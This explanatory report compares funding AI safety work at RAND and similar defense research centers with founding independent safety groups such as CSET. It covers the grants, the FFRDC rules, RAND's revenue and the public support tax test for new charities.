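# Funding Defense Research Centers or Founding Independent AI Safety Groups

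## The two kinds of institution and the money given to each

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, and private donors pay for much of it. Some of these donors mainly want to change what governments do. In the United States, they can fund work at a defense research center, a nonprofit that does analysis or engineering mainly for defense and security agencies. Examples include RAND, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). They can instead found or support an independent safety group, a nonprofit that exists mainly to reduce risks from advanced AI, by writing policy papers, doing technical research or testing AI models.

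In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a funder and adviser that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Matheny put the grant into a technology policy training program, which pays for fellowships, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. The same sum could have started a new group and, at roughly $200,000 per employee per year, paid a staff of twelve for a little over two years.

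Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in one sentence. Its staff admired Matheny's earlier work and thought RAND was well placed to use the money. That work was at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research-funding arm, in the White House, and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the gift. The stated reasons include no comparison between RAND and a new group, so that comparison has to be based on other evidence.

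### RAND, MITRE, IDA and the FFRDC

RAND is a nonprofit research organization that dates from 1948. It has four offices in the United States, three in Europe and one in Australia, and it runs a graduate school of public policy. Besides defense, it studies health care and education, and it does research for federal agencies, state governments, universities, foundations and companies.

Its closest tie to government is through four federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. An FFRDC is a unit that an outside organization runs for a government agency under a long-term agreement. The agency, known as the sponsor, pays for the center and approves its work. In the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers*, the Pentagon says such centers exist because some long-term needs for research or analysis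 "cannot be met as effectively by government or other private-sector resources". According to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, the centers must stay free of conflicts of interest and fully disclose their affairs to the sponsor.

The Department of Defense (recent official usage calls it the Department of War) supports ten FFRDCs, and RAND runs three of them:

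- Project AIR FORCE, for the Air Force, which dates from 1948.
- The Arroyo Center, for the Army, from 1982.
- The National Defense Research Institute, from 1984. RAND's *About NSRD* names its sponsors as the Office of the Secretary, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the defense agencies and the defense intelligence community.

The fourth, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, works for the Department of Homeland Security. All four RAND centers produce only studies and analysis. They don't build hardware or run laboratories.

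Only "portions" of RAND have FFRDC status, according to a 2017 copy of the *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*. The rest of RAND can take money from anyone its rules allow, and donors can fund that part most easily. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, philanthropy lets its researchers take on questions "too big, too complex, or too new for our clients to address". The risks of advanced AI fitted that description well in 2023.

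MITRE and IDA follow the same model but do different work. MITRE mainly does systems engineering, and its centers include the Center for Advanced Aviation System Development, which it runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. IDA runs a Pentagon studies center dating from 1956 and a communications and computing center for the National Security Agency. It also runs the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which does analysis for the White House science office. *Report to the President* (Olszewski and Kulinowski, 2025) lists emerging technologies among that institute's subjects, along with space, education and public health.

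### How an independent safety group differs

The two kinds of institution differ most plainly in purpose. RAND would still have plenty of other research if it stopped working on AI, but an independent safety group works only on AI. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and it would have no reason to exist if nobody thought those capabilities mattered.

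Their sources of income differ as much. RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, but most of its income comes from federal agencies, and donations supplement it. A young safety group typically depends on grants from a few foundations and wealthy individuals, has little contract income, and may well get most of its budget from one funder.

RAND, like most American AI safety groups, is a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. It easily qualifies as a "publicly supported" organization, which under US tax law means that a substantial part of its support comes from government or the general public. A group that depends on one private foundation has to plan to meet this test, because the usual calculation counts only a small part of any single private donor's money as public support. The larger legal difference is that RAND has standing agreements with sponsors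 and a new group does not.

Some projects involve both kinds of institution. According to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference work, RAND and METR have a joint project for evaluating AI safety called Canary, with $10 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic collaboration. The wiki rates this entry only partly confirmed, so the sum may be wrong. CSET is a different kind of hybrid, a policy group founded with donor money inside a university.

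### The gifts to RAND

The $5.5 million gift was the first of several. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million six months later, in October 2023. More followed in 2024 and 2025. The table lists the gifts Open Philanthropy made under its program on risks from advanced AI and assigns each to RAND's fiscal year, which runs from October to September.

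| Award date | Amount | RAND fiscal year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | 2023 | $5.5 million |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | 2024 | $16 million |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | 2024 | $18.5 million |
| July 2024 | $5 million | 2024 | $23.5 million |
| August 2024 | $6 million | 2024 | $29.5 million |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | 2025 | $32 million |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | 2025 | $42 million |

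The first six rows total $32 million and are discretionary gifts, meaning the recipient's head decides where the money goes. The descriptions barely change from one gift to the next, and Open Philanthropy described the $2.5 million gift of 2024 in almost the same terms as the original. The $6 million gift that August went to a single unit, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, but Open Philanthropy presented the choice of unit as Matheny's. The record for the May 2025 gift is Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the same gift can appear under either name and should be counted only once.

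The $42 million excludes any gifts made in 2026, and the table may also be incomplete for earlier years. RAND's accounts show that at the end of September 2025 donors had promised it about $51 million that they had not yet paid. One unnamed donor owed about 68% of that, or some $35 million, far more than the $10 million gift made that month could explain. Either RAND had a second private backer with larger pledges outstanding than any in the table, or Open Philanthropy had promised more than these seven gifts.

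Biosecurity money should be counted separately because Open Philanthropy gave it under another program, on the advice of another grantmaker, Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Sources differ on whether the amount was $10 million, $14 million or $16.5 million. Open Philanthropy's own figure, from May 2024, is $14 million, for a gift to be spent, again at Matheny's discretion, on policy research, technical research and training in biosecurity. The other two figures might reflect an earlier and a later stage of the same support, but that is a guess. With the $14 million, Open Philanthropy's giving to RAND in both fields comes to $56 million. The other figures would make it $52 million or $58.5 million, so the choice makes little difference to the total.

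An older grant shows how unusual the discretionary form is. In 2014 Vermont passed a law that required a report on legalizing marijuana but set aside no money for it. A state official found $20,000, but Beau Kilmer, the RAND researcher who would lead the work, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. Good Ventures paid the missing $103,000. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains the reasoning at length: who would write the report, which topics the law required, the deadline of January 15, 2015, and the risk that a cheaper researcher would have done nearly as well. The donor noted that RAND's rates "strike us as fairly high". That was a project grant, tied to an agreed piece of work. The gift of April 2023 was more than fifty times larger, and its public justification was a small fraction of the length. Open Philanthropy may have studied the case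 for it privately, but outsiders can learn much more about why RAND received the $103,000 than about why it received the $42 million.

### How much of RAND's income this is

Press and trade accounts usually give RAND's fiscal 2024 revenue as $514 million, and Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, puts the federal share at $328 million. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, with an audit opinion dated April 2026, restate the 2024 total as $510.7 million, mainly because RAND had booked some conditional contract and grant revenue too early. They give 2025 revenue as $555.7 million.

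| Source of revenue | Fiscal 2024 (restated) | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | $426.5 million | $426.2 million |
| Contributions | $32.7 million | $96.7 million |
| Investment income and gains | $49.2 million | $30.1 million |
| Other | $2.3 million | $2.7 million |
| Total | $510.7 million | $555.7 million |

The accounts give no dollar figure for total federal revenue, but they show that federal agencies supplied 89% of RAND's US contracts and grants in 2024 and 92% in 2025. Those percentages exclude foreign clients, gifts and investment returns. The audits that organizations spending federal money must file give a better measure of the federal share. ProcurementExpress' *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles them, shows that RAND spent $315.4 million of federal awards in 2024 and $323.0 million in 2025, or 62% and 58% of its total revenue. The 2024 share is slightly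 below the 64% implied by the $328 million. The Pentagon is the largest payer but not the only one. Washington Technology's *2024 Top 100* (2024), a ranking of federal contractors, lists RAND with $170.6 million of defense revenue and $111.7 million of civilian revenue.

The AI gifts are small compared with RAND's revenue. The four gifts from fiscal 2024, the peak year, totaled $24 million, or 4.7% of that year's revenue. The two from fiscal 2025 equaled 2.2% of revenue. RAND's *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* (2026) lists federal awards line by line, and it shows that RAND spent $46.2 million in fiscal 2025 alone under one award from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. That is more than all seven gifts combined, which were made over two and a half years.

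Open Philanthropy's gifts were a larger share of RAND's contributions than of its total revenue. The president and the board have the most freedom over contributions, though donors restrict many of these too. Most federal money is tied to a specific task, and Matheny cannot move it to a subject he thinks neglected. If RAND booked all $24 million as contributions in fiscal 2024, the gifts made up nearly three-quarters of that year's contributions. This comparison cannot be exact, because RAND records an unconditional promise in the year the promise is made, which may not match the award date in a donor's database. If the biosecurity gift fell in the same year, the sum would exceed all the contributions RAND recorded. Still, for a time Open Philanthropy probably supplied a large part of the money that RAND's president could direct, though almost none of the money that kept the institution running.

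That had changed by fiscal 2025. Contributions nearly tripled, to $96.7 million, and that year's two AI gifts amount to about 13% of the total. RAND had been raising money widely. RAND (2024) announced that its most ambitious campaign ever had raised more than $466 million. The five AI gifts up to August 2024 come to about 6% of that, if the campaign counted them all.

The federal share also helps explain why RAND features here rather than MITRE or IDA. A donor needs an organization with work that a sponsor does not direct, and RAND has a large organization outside its FFRDCs and has long taken foundation grants. It is less clear whether MITRE or IDA has received comparable money for AI safety. Neither has featured in the public argument over AI philanthropy as RAND has, which suggests that neither has received a series of gifts on this scale, but smaller or unadvertised grants could easily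 escape notice. Money does pass between these institutions in other ways. For example, RAND lists MITRE among the organizations that commissioned at least $100,000 of work active in fiscal 2025.

Which route serves a donor better depends on six things. Three are access to officials and how soon it comes, credibility with those officials, and clearances, the government's permission to see classified material. The others are agenda control, meaning who picks the questions and decides what to publish; dependence on funders, which becomes visible when one leaves; and exposure, the harm done when journalists report on a funding tie, as they did with the gifts to RAND.

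## What a gift buys inside a defense research center

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 without specifying a project, so people inside RAND decided how to use it. Jason Matheny chose the programs. RAND spent part of the money on its running costs, researchers billed their hours to the rest, and colleagues reviewed their drafts before publication.

### From the gift to a published study

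Matheny's allocation of most of the gifts is public, but only in outline. Open Philanthropy reported that he divided the $10.5 million gift of October 2023 among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for research on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. It did not publish how much each received.

Below the president, a division usually settles the details. The Technology and Security Policy Center, for example, belonged to RAND Global and Emerging Risks, a division with an outside advisory board that gives guidance on its research priorities. In May 2026, RAND listed 24 board members, including the chair, former defense secretary Chuck Hagel. Most of the others come from investment firms and other businesses, and none has a listed affiliation with Coefficient Giving.

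Some donors give RAND much less discretion. Benny Hu, who established a Taiwan Initiative there in 2019, paid for a chair in Taiwan policy, and RAND (2026) announced in October that Amanda Hsiao, a China analyst, would hold it. Hu's gift determined the subject and RAND chose the scholar, whereas Open Philanthropy's discretionary gifts left both choices to RAND.

RAND also has to cover its overhead, meaning the offices, computer systems, accountants and managers that its projects share. Federal cost rules require a contractor to spread these costs proportionally across all its work, including privately funded work, so that the Pentagon doesn't subsidize a foundation's research. If RAND charged a gift less than its share, it would have to cover the difference with other unrestricted money.

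Open Philanthropy's public records do not show how much of any gift went to overhead. Suppose, as an invented example, that RAND adds 50 cents of overhead to each dollar of salaries and other direct costs. A third of the $5.5 million gift would then go to overhead, leaving about $3.7 million for direct work. If a year of a researcher's time costs between $300,000 and $450,000 with everything included, the gift buys 12 to 18 researcher-years. A new group at $200,000 per employee would get about 27 employee-years, but that total includes its managers and office staff, whose equivalents at RAND are already in the overhead. The real gap is therefore smaller, though RAND is probably still the more expensive place to buy a year of research. Good Ventures thought its rates high even in 2014.

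Most of what remains pays for the time of staff who come from the wider institution rather than a separate workforce hired for donors. The AI work is now done at the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). According to RAND, CAST draws on researchers from the whole institution and students at the graduate school, and people can usually work for it full-time or part-time. In its list of economists, RAND describes Ismael Arciniegas Rueda as a senior economist, head of CAST's work on AI and energy, and professor at the graduate school.

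Researchers also move between the parts of RAND that serve different funders. In May, RAND (2026) named Anu Narayanan to lead its National Security Research Division. She has worked on studies for the Air Force, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the departments of Homeland Security and Energy, and earlier held management posts at the Arroyo Center and Project AIR FORCE. A researcher who moves this way can work for a donor one month and a military service the next, as long as the hours are charged to the right account.

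For a donor who wants to influence government, much of the appeal is that the same researchers also work on government projects. Someone who spends half the year on Air Force questions learns what officials worry about and which of them to call. But the donor's project competes for these researchers with the projects of government sponsors, who supply most of RAND's income.

Finally, the draft goes through quality assurance, which RAND says covers all its research, whoever paid for it. Typically, experts who did not work on a study read the draft, and its authors have to answer their criticisms. RAND's *NSRD Leadership* lists a quality assurance manager for the National Security Research Division, and the Arroyo Center has one too. Review takes time, but it exposes arguments about AI risk to colleagues who may not share the donor's concerns, which is useful if the donor wants work that will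 persuade a skeptical official. An independent group can also recruit outside reviewers, but it can skip them when it is in a hurry.

### Why the money stays outside the FFRDCs

CAST and the rest of the Global and Emerging Risks division are separate from RAND's four FFRDCs. The reasons are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire FAR, and the new text moves the FFRDC rules from section 35.017 to sections 35.401 to 35.409. A side-by-side comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows the old headings carried over under new numbers. The rewrite is not yet final, so agencies use it through class deviations, which are formal permissions to depart from the official text. The Pentagon adopted the new version on February 1, 2026, through the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary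 Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. The official text still contained the older section in March, as *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* shows.

On September 18, 2026 the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, proposed a permanent version and invited comments until October 19. *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that virtually all federal agencies had already adopted the interim texts and that the council gave no date for final rules. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) lists the main changes to the research chapter, and none concerns FFRDCs, so the substance of the FFRDC rules is likely to stay as it is.

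The rewritten text, which the government publishes as *FAR Overhaul*, requires a sponsor and its center to sign a sponsoring agreement. The agreement can run for up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time. It must state the center's purpose, provide for an orderly ending, include a plan for any money the center holds in reserve, and specify whether the center may work for anyone besides the sponsor.

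An FFRDC gets special access to government employees, facilities and data, including private companies' sensitive information. In exchange, it may not use that access to compete with private firms. It also may not bid against them for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. It can work for agencies other than its sponsor when the private sector cannot do the work.

Before each renewal the sponsor has to check whether it still needs the center and whether someone else could do the job. It also has to assess whether the center has stayed objective, responds quickly and controls its costs. The head of the agency approves the decision. If the sponsor no longer needs the center, another agency can take it over. If none does, the center has to wind down.

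A foundation that paid for a study at an FFRDC would be a "nonsponsor", the regulation's term for a funder that is not party to the sponsoring agreement. The sponsor decides whether and how the center may take such money, and the work has to fit the center's mission. If a foundation wanted Project AIR FORCE to study how an AI system might escape its developers' control, the Air Force would have to agree that the subject fit that mission. The regulation's older text included profit-making companies among the nonsponsors an agreement might allow, while the new text mentions only government bodies and nonprofits. Both lists are examples, so the change makes no clear difference to a foundation.

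These limits apply to the center, not to the organization that runs it. The bar on competing does not cover the parent organization's other work, and the sponsor's right to disclosure concerns the center's affairs "as an FFRDC".

| | Inside an FFRDC | In the rest of RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pay | The sponsor, and others if the sponsoring agreement allows it | Anyone RAND's own policies allow |
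| Subjects | Must fit the center's purpose and mission | RAND and the funder decide |
| Bidding for federal contracts | Barred, except to run an FFRDC | Allowed |
| Review by the payer | By the sponsor, before each renewal | Whatever the funder asks for |

The two sides still share a board. The Department of War may not fund an FFRDC if one of the center's trustees sits on the board of a company with Pentagon contracts, unless the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy. This rule would therefore apply if a major donor with such a company seat joined RAND's board.

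A donor cannot get FFRDC status for a new group, because only an agency can create a center. The agency has to show that existing sources cannot meet the need, give at least 90 days' public notice and get approval from the agency head. If defense appropriations will fund the center, the agency also has to report to Congress and wait 60 days. A donor can instead give to an organization that already runs such centers and lets its researchers move between them and other work.

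### What MITRE and IDA can accept

The same regulation covers MITRE and IDA. Both are charities that can accept gifts, and the FFRDC rules don't stop either from doing privately funded work outside its centers. In practice, they offer donors fewer opportunities than RAND does.

IDA is probably the hardest of the three to fund. Almost all of its work is done in its FFRDCs, and it has long presented itself as working for government and not for industry. A foundation grant for AI research would most likely have to go through one of the centers, with the sponsor's consent. IDA's Center for Communications and Computing is one of three laboratory-like centers that the Pentagon allows to respond to announcements for research and technology programs. This unusual freedom helps it win more federal work but doesn't help a private donor.

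MITRE has more room for privately funded work. In 2019 it set up a separate foundation, MITRE Engenuity, to work with companies on shared problems such as cyber defense, and member companies paid for much of that work. A donor could plausibly fund the engineering side of AI safety there, such as test methods or security tools. MITRE is less suited to policy studies that no agency has requested.

RAND, by contrast, seeks such gifts. It has donor-funded chairs and a graduate school, and it states on CAST's web page that much of the center's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors" and gives an address for contributions. The three institutions differ more because of their habits and structure than because of the law, so the boards of MITRE and IDA could reduce the difference.

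### What RAND built with the money

CAST succeeded two centers, the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats. Its subjects include the security of advanced AI systems, the computing power and electricity they need, their possible use in making biological weapons, and the law and policy of AI regulation. It also works on detecting new pathogens and on "mirror life", a possible form of life built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger people, animals and plants. Another project aims to build AI analysts that can do some of the center's research.

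CAST's list of research areas is broad but doesn't include alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, which many independent safety groups treat as central. A donor who cares mainly about alignment would be paying for a lot of other work.

The best-known publication from this part of RAND is probably a 2024 study, led by Sella Nevo, of how AI companies can prevent the theft of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. It sets out five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. Companies and officials could use these levels as a common scale.

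RAND's AI work for sponsors tends to start from the sponsor's needs. In 2025, the Army wanted advice on pairing soldiers with AI-guided machines (RAND, 2025). The researchers expected trust to be the main difficulty and recommended starting with simple tasks, as a unit would with a new recruit. Asking how a private company should guard its model weights was less obviously any military service's job. Donors do not pay for all of RAND's broader AI work, however. RAND lists the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office among its clients for fiscal 2025.

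It is hard to tell how many people the gifts support. CAST's page gives no headcount, and a headcount would mislead anyway because so many staff divide their time. At the rates assumed above, the $42 million in AI gifts would pay for roughly 93 to 140 researcher-years, or 17 to 26 full-time researchers from the first gift in April 2023 to the end of the last grant in September 2028. The real number must be lower because a good part of the money went to fellowships and the graduate school, though CAST's total staff could be larger because it has other donors.

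The China center that Matheny started with the October 2023 gift is now the China Research Center, in the same division as CAST. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) lists the division's other units, including a forecasting initiative and a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). A donor worried about AI had a reason to pay for expertise on China, because any international limit on AI would need China's agreement. But a China center will also study trade, Taiwan and the Chinese military, and the public record of the gift contains no requirement that it focus on AI.

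A gift to the graduate school supports people more than publications. The school, formerly the Pardee RAND Graduate School and now the RAND School of Public Policy, has what RAND describes as the country's oldest and largest doctoral program in public policy. It also offers a master's degree in technology policy. The gift's effects come slowly, as graduates take jobs in government and elsewhere, and it would be hard to trace any one career back to it.

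Canary, the joint testing project with METR, is the largest single item with a public price, and other donors paid for most of it. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) gives the total as about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR. This replaces the Longterm Wiki's figure of $10 million. If the remaining $21 million or so went mostly to RAND, that was half the value of Open Philanthropy's seven AI gifts combined.

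In the partnership, METR measures whether AI systems can carry out tasks autonomously, and RAND concentrates on misuse, particularly in biology. According to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), the aim was that by 2027 any new AI system could go through rigorous safety evaluation before its release. The page supports the pairing by citing METR's credibility with leading AI developers, the UK AI Safety Institute's use of METR's open-source software, and RAND's more than 75 years of security research. The Audacious Project funds the work, so its account naturally stresses the strengths. The 2027 target is for testing capacity, and neither RAND nor METR can make a company hand over a model.

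Discretionary money also lets a center's president add to an outside grant without waiting for a sponsor to take an interest. RAND's *Canary* credits the Audacious Project with the main funding commitment and RAND's discretionary research funds with paying for related work. Matheny was enthusiastic about the project because it was RAND's first to assess advanced AI systems while companies were still developing them.

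### The bet on Jason Matheny

Open Philanthropy gave a one-sentence case for funding RAND, and about half of it, read literally, was a judgment about Matheny. The record of the October 2023 gift contains no further reasons. Six of the seven gifts also let him decide how to spend the money.

The timing fits that reading. RAND (2022) announced that Matheny would take over on July 5 of that year from Michael Rich, who had led the institution since 2011. The first AI gift came nine months later. All seven AI gifts came during Matheny's presidency, whereas the money for the Vermont study, which was unrelated to AI, came under Rich.

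The donor did not have to persuade Matheny that the subject mattered. RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), published a month after he became president, lists preventing technological disaster among his few priorities. The gifts therefore probably did more to expand and speed up RAND's AI work than to change its direction. A discretionary gift was a reasonable choice because the person spending the money already agreed with the donor about what mattered. Under a president with other interests, the same kind of gift could go to health care or education.

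The gifts may also have added less AI research than they paid for. A president who wanted that research might have funded some of it from other flexible money, which the gift then freed for something else. This concern is weaker for the gifts of 2023 and 2024 than for those of 2025, because Matheny probably had less flexible money from other donors in the earlier years.

Nobody yet knows whether the program would survive Matheny's departure, because he was still president in October 2026. Some signs suggest it could. In March 2026, the division that houses CAST got a new head, Matan Chorev, a former senior official on the State Department's policy planning staff who had joined RAND only a year earlier. The centers carried on under him. Open Philanthropy records that Trevor Levin, not Luke Muehlhauser, recommended the August 2024 gift, so the relationship did not rest on one grantmaker. The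 September 2025 grant runs for three years, which gives RAND some assurance of support whoever is in charge.

Other parts of the arrangement look fragile. A new RAND president could send new discretionary money elsewhere and stop adding RAND's own funds to projects such as Canary, and no sponsor would have reason to object. CAST would keep its staff and outside donors for a time, so shrinking it would be easier than closing it.

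Independent groups have this problem too, and it is often worse for them because a founder's departure can end the organization. But CSET continued after Matheny, its founding director, left for the White House.

The Ford Foundation's support for RAND in 1948 shows how a gift can outlast the people involved. RAND began in 1946 as Project RAND, an Army Air Forces research contract with Douglas Aircraft. Other manufacturers soon suspected that Douglas would profit from the advice its project gave the Air Force, and Douglas feared that officials would deny it contracts to avoid appearing to favor it. In May 1948 RAND's leaders incorporated it as a separate nonprofit, which needed working capital. By the usual account, the Ford Foundation lent it $100,000 interest-free and guaranteed another $300,000 of bank credit.

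Together those sums come to about $5 million in 2023 prices, close to the size of Open Philanthropy's first AI gift, but they had a much larger effect. In 1948 the money allowed RAND to leave Douglas, a company with a stake in its findings, while the Air Force went on paying for nearly all its research. The gift of April 2023 was about 1% of the revenue RAND reported for the following year, and it added programs to an institution that would have carried on without them. Ford increased its support in 1952, and RAND used the money to start research of its own choosing outside the Air Force contract. RAND had five presidents before Matheny, and through every change of president it stayed independent of Douglas and kept using private money for its own questions.

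## What it takes to found an independent safety group

A gift to RAND goes to an institution that already has researchers, accountants, reviewers and a legal identity, but a donor who backs a new group has to wait while its founders find a leader, a legal home, money and staff. After that, the group needs something worth publishing and officials who will listen. These stages overlap, and raising money is sometimes the quickest.

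### From the founder to the first briefing

Donors can't produce a founder on demand. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET, and much of its argument for the grant concerned CSET's founder, Jason Matheny. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, he combined government experience, national security qualifications and an interest in cost-effective charity "to a unique degree". Staff had checked his reputation in confidential conversations with leaders in defense, intelligence and policy. If they judged him correctly, the grant would be hard to repeat with another founder.

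Founders may become scarcer relative to money. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* discusses an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe about the fortunes AI companies are creating. By that estimate, the new money could support the equivalent of 5,000 Institutes for Progress (a Washington think tank on innovation policy) and will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. A donor who would rather fund a new group than RAND may not find anyone good to run it.

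The group also needs a legal entity to operate under. One option is to incorporate a separate charity under state law and then have the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognize it as tax-exempt. In January 2026 the IRS was deciding 80% of full applications within 191 days, according to Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn't recognized name change?*. It decides 80% of short-form applications within 22 days, but only very small organizations may use that form, so a group with a multimillion-dollar grant has to file the full application. An applicant may ask for faster treatment if losing a pending grant would harm its ability to keep operating, according to the IRS's *Applying for exemption*.

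A founder in a hurry can instead use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that takes in a project, employs its staff and keeps its accounts, usually for a fee of 5% to 10% of the project's money. (Fiscal sponsors are unrelated to the government sponsors of FFRDCs.) The project can start within weeks, but leaving later costs money. Open Philanthropy made two grants, of $990,000 and $460,000, just to cover the separation of the Centre for Effective Altruism from its host, Effective Ventures.

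The remaining choice is to start within a university, which can hire staff and receive grants from the first day. CSET took this route. Matheny left IARPA in 2018, the grant came in January 2019, and *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019) announced the launch on February 28. The founding team included a former senior CIA analyst, a former Pentagon cyber official and a former chief judge of the military appeals court. Helen Toner, who led strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

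Officials already knew many people on that team, which is rare for a new group. In June 2019, Toner testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and CSET published early reports on immigration and the AI workforce that autumn.

Redwood Research, a technical group in Berkeley, took longer to settle on its main subject. It began in 2021 and published its first paper, on training a language model to avoid a specified kind of failure, the next year. It became known for its work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their developers. Its main paper on AI control came out in December 2023.

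| | CSET | Redwood Research | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2019 | 2021 | June 2026 |
| Legal home | Georgetown University | Its own charity | A new nonprofit |
| Early funding | $55 million over five years | $9.4 million in four grants | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions |
| Documented timing | About three months from launch to first testimony | About two and a half years to its best-known paper | Six weeks from first talk with the donor to a confirmed grant |

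The three groups had different aims, so their timings can't be used to rank them. Resolution's six weeks show how fast a large donor can now decide, but not when the group will produce useful research. A donor who wants officials to hear from a new group within months should look for a founding team like CSET's. If the staff have to discover their subject first, two or three years is more realistic.

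### How CSET used Georgetown's name

CSET's staff and research program were new, but much of its standing came from Georgetown, which was familiar even to officials who had never heard of CSET. Georgetown placed it in the Walsh School of Foreign Service, which trains many American diplomats and security officials. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown* presented the university's "extensive networks in security policy" as part of the arrangement.

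Matheny said he started it because "there's huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply," according to a press report that Webiography's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2024) reposts. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that national security officials often equated technological superiority with security, and so neglected accidents and arms races. The staff wanted advisers from within the national security field who could argue against this view.

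Open Philanthropy also published its doubts, which it did not do for its first gift to RAND. It worried that advice on advanced AI might be premature when so little was known about the risks, that drawing officials' attention to AI might lead to regulation too early and do harm, and that new organizations run into unforeseen trouble. It would also have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

Matheny left for the White House in early 2021. That August, Open Philanthropy added $38.9 million over three years, on top of $8 million in January. CSET put the increase at $42 million and its total funding at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The two accounts don't quite match, but in both, Open Philanthropy renewed its support after the person it had bet on left. Dewey Murdick, a member of the founding team, took over as director. By then the center had more than 50 full-time staff and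 had produced more than 120 reports, or about four a month since its launch.

CSET is part of Georgetown but relied on funders outside the university, and other donors gave much less than Open Philanthropy. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a one-year grant of $275,000 in October 2024, about 2% of what Open Philanthropy gave CSET in an average year.

### The tax test for a group with one large donor

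If CSET had been a separate charity, its reliance on one donor would have caused a tax problem. US law treats every 501(c)(3) organization as a private foundation unless it shows otherwise. Foundations face stricter rules than public charities, so new groups try to qualify as "publicly supported", usually by showing that at least a third of their support comes from government and the general public. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes a second test, for charities that earn fees from their work, but that test excludes money from substantial contributors, so it is little help to a group with one big donor.

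Under the usual test, a gift from one person, company or private foundation counts as public support only up to 2% of the organization's total support, though the whole gift counts toward that total. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) gives the example of an organization with $100,000 of support, which can count only the first $2,000 of any one donor's gift.

Suppose a new policy group receives $10 million over the test period, $9 million of it from one private foundation. The rest comes from many donors, none of whom gives more than $200,000.

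| Source | Amount given | Amount that counts as public support |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | $9,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Small donors | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $10,000,000 | $1,200,000, or 12% |

The group falls well short of the one-third mark. If the foundation still gave $9 million, small donors would have to give about $4.1 million for the group to reach it. A larger foundation gift would raise that amount, making the test harder to pass.

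At 12% the group can still qualify under a fallback called the facts and circumstances test, which requires at least 10% public support and a genuine, continuing effort to attract more. The regulation, which Tax Notes reproduces, lists other evidence that the IRS weighs. A board of experts and community leaders helps, as does support from many people rather than one family. A think tank can also point to scholarly studies that it publishes regularly and that the public or universities widely use. The closer a group is to 10%, the stronger this other evidence has to be. The group makes its case on Schedule A of its annual return.

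*How to retain public charity status*, by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, advises charities to treat this test as a fallback and work toward one-third public support. In the example, if the small donors gave less than about $780,000, the group's public support would fall below 10% and it would fail this test too.

Recruiting a few more foundations doesn't solve the problem quickly. Each donor above the cap adds two percentage points, so a group funded entirely by such gifts would need five donors to reach 10% and 17 to pass one-third. FAR.AI, a technical safety group, has one of the broader funding bases in the field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET among the group's principal supporters. If the cap applied to all four and nobody else gave, countable support would be only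 8%.

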